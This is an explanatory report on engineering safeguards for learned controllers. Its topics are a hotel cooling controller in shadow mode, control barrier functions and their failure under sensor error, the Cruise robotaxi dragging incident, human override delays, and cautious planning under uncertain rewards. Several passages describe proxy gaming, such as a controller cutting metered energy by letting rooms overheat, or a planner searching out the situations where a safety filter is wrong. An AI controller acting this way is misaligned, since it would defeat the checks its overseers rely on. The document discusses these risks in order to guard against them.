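In November 2026, *From Data to Valves* described a cooling system for hotels that combines checks before and during operation. A small computer in each building runs three learned programs. A forecaster predicts temperatures five minutes ahead, a controller recommends how far to open each chilled-water valve, and an energy baseline estimates what the hotel would have used under its old controls. The team trained the controller on a learned estimate of future reward and a hand-written reward that covers comfort, energy use and valve movement. The trained controller outputs a valve position directly, without comparing plans.

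The forecaster learns from every new reading, so a bad reading could teach it something false. Five gates limit the damage:

- The missing-reading gate fills gaps from the unit's own pattern over recent days.
- The range gate limits values to a plausible range.
- The number gate replaces infinite or undefined values with zero.
- The learning gate blocks invalid updates and limits the size of the rest.
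- The lifecycle gate rejects faulty cycles and refuses to load a saved model that doesn't match the software.

In a replay of hotel data, three single-reading jumps of 3.3 to 5.1°C disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles. The gates protect the forecaster but do not check whether the controller's decisions are good. They also would not reject readings from a thermometer that always reads 1 degree low, because each one looks plausible.

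Fixed rules that learning cannot change limit the controller to moving each valve by at most 10 percentage points per cycle. Since September 19, 2026, the controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units in one hotel, logging its recommendations while the old controls operate the valves. It produces recommendations for 95 units in less than 0.2 seconds, far less than the five minutes available.

In the early logs, the controller generally recommended more cooling for warmer rooms, but on one type of unit it kept switching between extreme valve positions. The energy readings were missing because a meter needed repair. Tests also found that 78 units were wrongly labeled as having an active controller when it was sending no commands.

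Shadow mode can't show what the controller's recommendations would have achieved. If the controller recommends closing a valve and the old controls leave it open, the next temperature reading reflects the open valve. The controller also receives data only from situations that the old controls create, and its own decisions would lead to others.

A unit can move from shadow to active operation after at least five hours if its predicted rate of rule violations is below 40%, or if an operator approves it. Separate software must also mark the unit as live before any command reaches a valve. Once the unit is active, a measured violation rate of 60% automatically returns it to shadow mode. A unit could therefore violate the rules half the time and stay active, but in a simulated comparison for one unit, comfort violations were already at 57.4% under historical operation. The learned controller reduced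 them to 42.3%.

That comparison is weak evidence because the simulator was unreliable. It predicted results by looking up similar moments in old records, where valves were often open in hot rooms because the old controls opened them in response to heat. A simulator that copies this pattern can make cooling appear to cause heat. For the other hotel, the simulator associated opening a valve with lower energy use on 26 of 45 units, the reverse of the real records. The team corrected the energy predictions but eventually stopped using the simulator.

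The new version learns each night from recorded operation and stays close to the policy already in use. Before a new policy replaces the old one, the software checks how far the new policy's recommendations depart from recorded actions, whether its estimates of future reward match what followed, and whether larger departures go in the physically sensible direction. A policy that stays close to the old controls will do well on the first measure but may not improve on them.

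*From Data to Valves* therefore distinguishes five levels of evidence.

| Level | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in a simulator | Performance in that simulator | Done for the first version |
| Tests on recorded days | How the policy relates to past operation | Replay tests done, nightly tests set up |
| Shadow mode | Quality of the recommendations | Running on 104 units |
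| Active pilot | Effects on comfort and energy | Not yet done |
| Certified savings | Savings against the energy baseline | Not yet done |

The team states that it has not yet established any comfort or energy benefit of the controller in a real building.

The energy baseline will supply the later result that the controller cannot produce for itself. The team fits it only to days when the old controls ran the building, and it uses no signal from the forecaster or the controller. The saving on day *d* is

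$$S_d = \hat{E}_d - E_d$$

where Ê is the baseline's estimate and *E* the metered energy use. If the baseline estimates 10,000 kWh and the meter shows 9,200, the saving is 800 kWh.

In the other hotel, the baseline predicted total energy use over 46 days of normal operation to within 0.07%. On an earlier 43-day test, it was off by 7.85% on average, more than the 5% the team allows, because the building had begun to use more energy in similar weather. An error that large could hide a real 5% saving or show one that didn't happen. The team reduced such errors by retraining the baseline on data from more recent days under the old controls, so it needs to keep running the old controls on some days after the new controller takes over.

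Even with a good baseline, energy savings take a long time to measure. The team calculates that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points, at 68% confidence, and about four months to measure a 5% saving with the same relative precision. The controller would make more than 8,000 decisions per unit in those four weeks. It could also lower the meter reading by letting rooms get too warm. The team recognized this danger when it wrote the reward, and gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller could have earned one by closing a valve.

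## Limits outside the reward model and caution about the reward

It can take weeks to find out whether a controller serves its purpose, and the controller makes thousands of decisions in the meantime. Engineers have two ways to limit the harm from errors in the reward without first finding those errors. They can restrict what the machine does regardless of the reward, or they can treat the reward as uncertain and choose actions that remain acceptable if parts of it are wrong.

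The simplest restriction is a bound on each command. The hotel cooling controller, for example, can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. If the reward model wrongly gives closed valves a high score, the controller can still close one completely, but closing a fully open valve takes 50 minutes, which gives people and other checks time to react. To keep a machine out of a bad state altogether, engineers need a limit that depends on the machine's state.

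### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* measures how far a machine is from the edge of the region that engineers consider safe. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let *h* fall quickly far from the edge but ever more slowly near it. Earlier methods often did not let it fall at all, which restricts a machine even when it is far from danger. In practice, according to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), engineers often use a constant rate γ, so that every command must satisfy

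$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\,h$$

Suppose a car must stay at least 10 meters behind the vehicle ahead. Then *h* is the gap minus 10 meters, and it falls at the closing speed, which is how fast the car gains on the other vehicle. With a gap of 20 meters and a rate of 0.5 per second, the closing speed may be at most 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 meters per second. If the planner requests 8, the safety filter sends 5, the closest permitted value. If the planner requests 3, the filter changes nothing. The limit shrinks with the gap, falling to 1 meter per second at 12 meters, so the car never quite reaches the 10-meter minimum.

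This guarantee assumes that the measured gap is correct. If the sensor reads 20 meters when the true gap is 14, the filter allows 5 meters per second, although the safe speed is 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2. If the reading stays 6 meters too high, the filter lets the true gap shrink toward 4 meters. An error of more than 10 meters would allow a collision. A filter outside the reward model can therefore fail together with it if both use the same sensor.

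In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) simulated such an error on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The controller's position estimate was 0.4 meters short of the true position, and the vehicle left the safe region after three seconds. Their remedy tightens the condition by the largest effect the error could have. In the car example, an error of up to 6 meters lowers the speed limit by 0.5 × 6 = 3 meters per second, to the safe value of 2. With this correction, the simulated Segway stayed in the safe region. The team also demonstrated the method on a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

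The correction slows the machine even when the sensor is right. A car with a true gap of 20 meters would also have to keep to 2 meters per second. The correction also requires a known bound on the error, which is hard to establish when a neural network estimates positions from images. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) notes that flaws in the sensors or the training data degrade such estimates. A larger safety margin tolerates larger errors, but according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), an excessive margin makes the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the estimated state.

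Neither Ames and colleagues nor Cosner and colleagues combined their filter with a learned reward. A planner that optimizes a learned score may make a filter fail more often, because its search can find the situations in which the filter is wrong. In the simulations by Khattar and colleagues, a safety check that shared the selector's faulty predictions let through more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew.

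### When no safe command is left

In the car example, the controller can set closing speed at will, but real brakes need time to change it. At a gap of 20 meters and a closing speed of 15 meters per second, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 16 meters to match the other vehicle's speed, and the car has only 10 meters before it reaches the minimum gap. Every command the car can carry out therefore leads to a violation. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety limits and the machine's limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For machines with linear equations of motion, they provide tests that show in advance where a permitted command will always exist.

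Another solution is to keep a simpler, trusted controller in reserve. Cosner and colleagues define a small region where this backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At every step, their filter lets the learned controller act only if the backup could still bring the machine into that region within a fixed time without leaving the larger safe region. DriveIRL's filter similarly checks that the car could still brake safely one second later.

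A filter can also keep a machine from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines controllers that would always reach their target without a filter. With one, the machine can stop elsewhere or repeat the same loop forever. For example, a robot whose target is directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle because every small sideways step departs from the requested direction.

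### A fallback that did harm

A fallback intended to reduce risk can increase it if it doesn't suit the situation. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The official findings illustrate this risk, although they concern an automatic maneuver after the collision, not a learned reward.

A human-driven car hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software then had to either stay in place or pull over out of traffic, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

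California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit and wrote in its order that the maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The order is quoted in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Cruise stated that the corrected software would have kept the car where it was.

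Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. A much simpler check ended the dragging. It responded to wheel slip, whatever the cause, and without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A crude check on a different signal can therefore limit the damage when a more sophisticated system misjudges the scene.

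Staying in place would have been better here, but it can sometimes cause harm. Cruise had faced heavy criticism because its stopped cars blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over.

### How much time a person has

Cruise's remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over when they connected. It had waited only about 0.05 seconds before moving again. Koopman argues that after such a collision, the car should have needed the remote staff's approval to move.

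Requiring a machine to wait for approval means that a slow response delays it, whereas a machine with a stop button continues until someone intervenes, so a slow response can lead to harm. Waiting is possible only where the machine can pause safely, which a car can usually do once it has stopped but not at highway speed.

Suppose a person needs two seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button. In that time, a controller that issues 50 commands per second sends 100 more, and a car moving at 15 meters per second travels 30 meters. A cooling plant controller that issues a command every five minutes will usually send none. Human override is therefore a realistic safeguard for slow processes, but a fast machine needs an automatic response that keeps it safe until a person can take over.

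Placing the person in the vehicle removes the delay of a remote connection. Koopman believes that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. But a safety driver must be paying attention to intervene in time, and the operator inside the Uber car that crashed in 2018 looked up from a phone only about a second before impact.

### Are limits easier to write than rewards?

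One objection to all these limits is that they move the specification problem instead of solving it. Engineers who can't fully specify what people want must now list everything the machine must not do, and that list can also be incomplete. BCOOLER, the cooling-plant controller, ended up with 83 limits, which sometimes left no permitted action. Cruise's engineers had written a response to collisions, but the car had to identify the kind of collision to choose the right response.

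Proponents of hard limits usually argue that a few limits are easier to state than a complete goal. Phan-Minh and colleagues built DriveIRL on this principle and used learning only for details that are hard to specify, such as how fast to approach other road users and how much room to leave them.

The reply is convincing for dangers that engineers can express as a distance, speed, force or temperature. A limit on the workspace would have kept Bakshi and Bose's simulated arm out of the corner where the scorer rated its position too highly. But it would not have ensured that the arm opened the drawer, because a limit can only rule out actions, and the scorer might have rated some other useless position highest.

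Wrong-object failures are harder to rule out. A limit against moving any other drawer would be too strict, because in the simulated drawer task the base policy nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes. A looser limit could allow nudges and still prevent the robot from opening the wrong drawer, but engineers would need a suitable limit for every object and instruction. The controller would also have to recognize which drawer the instruction meant, which the reward model failed to do.

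### Inverse reward design

Engineers can make a planner cautious wherever the reward may not reflect what they want, instead of listing every danger. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward as evidence of its designer's intentions only for the environments the designer had in mind.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward doesn't account for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive through. The training maps contained no lava, so adding a severe penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior there. The designer may well have wanted such a penalty.

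In the mathematical version, a path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let ŵ be the weights the designer wrote and *w* the weights that express what the designer wants. Let φ̂ be the average features of the behavior that ŵ produces on the training maps. The probability that the designer writes ŵ is

$$P(\hat{w}\mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \hat{\varphi}}$$

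where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*. Since the lava feature is always zero on the training maps, the weight on lava has no effect on the product *w* · φ̂, and the written reward provides no evidence about it.

The planner samples several plausible sets of weights and chooses the path with the best worst case. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and three samples add +2, 0 and −10 points respectively for a lava square. The direct path has six steps and crosses one lava square. The detour has ten steps.

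| Path | Lava +2 | Lava 0 | Lava −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −6 | −16 | −8.7 | −16 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The written reward, which ignores lava, favors the direct path, and so does the average over the samples. The robot takes the detour only when it plans for the worst case, so representing uncertainty about the reward isn't enough if the planner then averages over the samples.

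Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward's zero point is set. If one sampled reward gives every path 100 points less than the others do, it will always be the worst case and the planner will ignore the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to a reference. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The average behavior on the training maps worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps were similar. Like a penalty for leaving the base policy, this reference favors familiar behavior.

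In simulated grid tests of the method, a robot used the reward to plan its path. In one test, two sensors had always agreed about the terrain during training, but later one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. Caution would not help with a single thermometer that always reads 1 degree low, because every candidate reward would receive the same wrong reading.

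In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, which didn't include lava, so lava's score was arbitrary. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than one that optimized the fitted reward as given. Both did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava squares then looked like the target. Uncertainty about the reward weights can't help a robot tell lava from the target if its inputs don't distinguish them.

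The set of candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. Bakshi and Bose's five drawer scorers shared a mistake, so planning for the worst of their scores would probably not have helped much. To prevent wrong-object failures, at least one candidate would have to distinguish the drawers. Luo and colleagues had to supply that information from outside the reward model, with re-rendered images.

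Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another form of caution, in which policies choose actions that receive similar rewards under most of the sampled weights. Such a policy would also avoid the gold if its value differed too much across the samples.

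### Training for the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Their method needs no list of terrain types or other features. If *C* is the set of all rewards with an assumed correlation ρ with the proxy, they look for the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in C}\ J(\pi, R)$$

The worst reward in the set matches the proxy only as far as the correlation requires, and otherwise gives low values to whatever the new policy does more often than the base policy. Training against this reward discourages the policy from relying on behavior whose reward the correlation barely constrains.

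Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulation by training policies on mostly hand-written proxies. They compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on visiting frequencies. The table gives returns relative to the base policy, whose return is 0. The worst-case figures exclude situations that the base policy never visits.

| Training method | Traffic, true return | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, true return | Pandemic, worst case | Tomatoes, true return | Tomatoes, worst case |
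|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 16.9 | −19,600 | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 6.3 | −1.5 |
| Penalty with better frequency estimates | 10.3 | −13,500 | 1.2 | −4,460,000 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Worst-case training | 12.7 | −268 | 1.3 | −63 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

In the traffic and tomato tasks, worst-case training produced true returns about a quarter lower than the original penalty did. Improving the frequency estimates alone lowered the original method's true return even more, so much of the loss probably comes from keeping the policy close to familiar behavior rather than from planning for the worst case. In the pandemic task, the cautious methods also had better true returns, because the policy trained with the original penalty did worse than the base policy.

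Every worst case in the table is negative, while the base policy's worst case is 0 because all rewards in the set give it the same average. An engineer who cared only about the worst case would therefore keep the base policy and give up any improvement. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule also keeps the base policy whenever it stops searching.

The method also depends on the assumed correlation, which engineers can't measure without knowing the true reward. In the traffic task, when the actual correlation was 0.3, a policy trained for that value had a worst case of −268, while one trained for 0.5 had a worst case of −19,500. Assuming too low a correlation can make a policy needlessly cautious, so Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

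Caution reduces performance less when engineers know which features the true reward could depend on. Another version of the method excludes many implausible rewards by considering only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The true return was 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic task, and the worst case among the remaining rewards was above the base policy, at +0.20 and +0.65. But when Liu and colleagues allowed for features missing from the proxy, such as commuting time or the political consequences of a lockdown, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.
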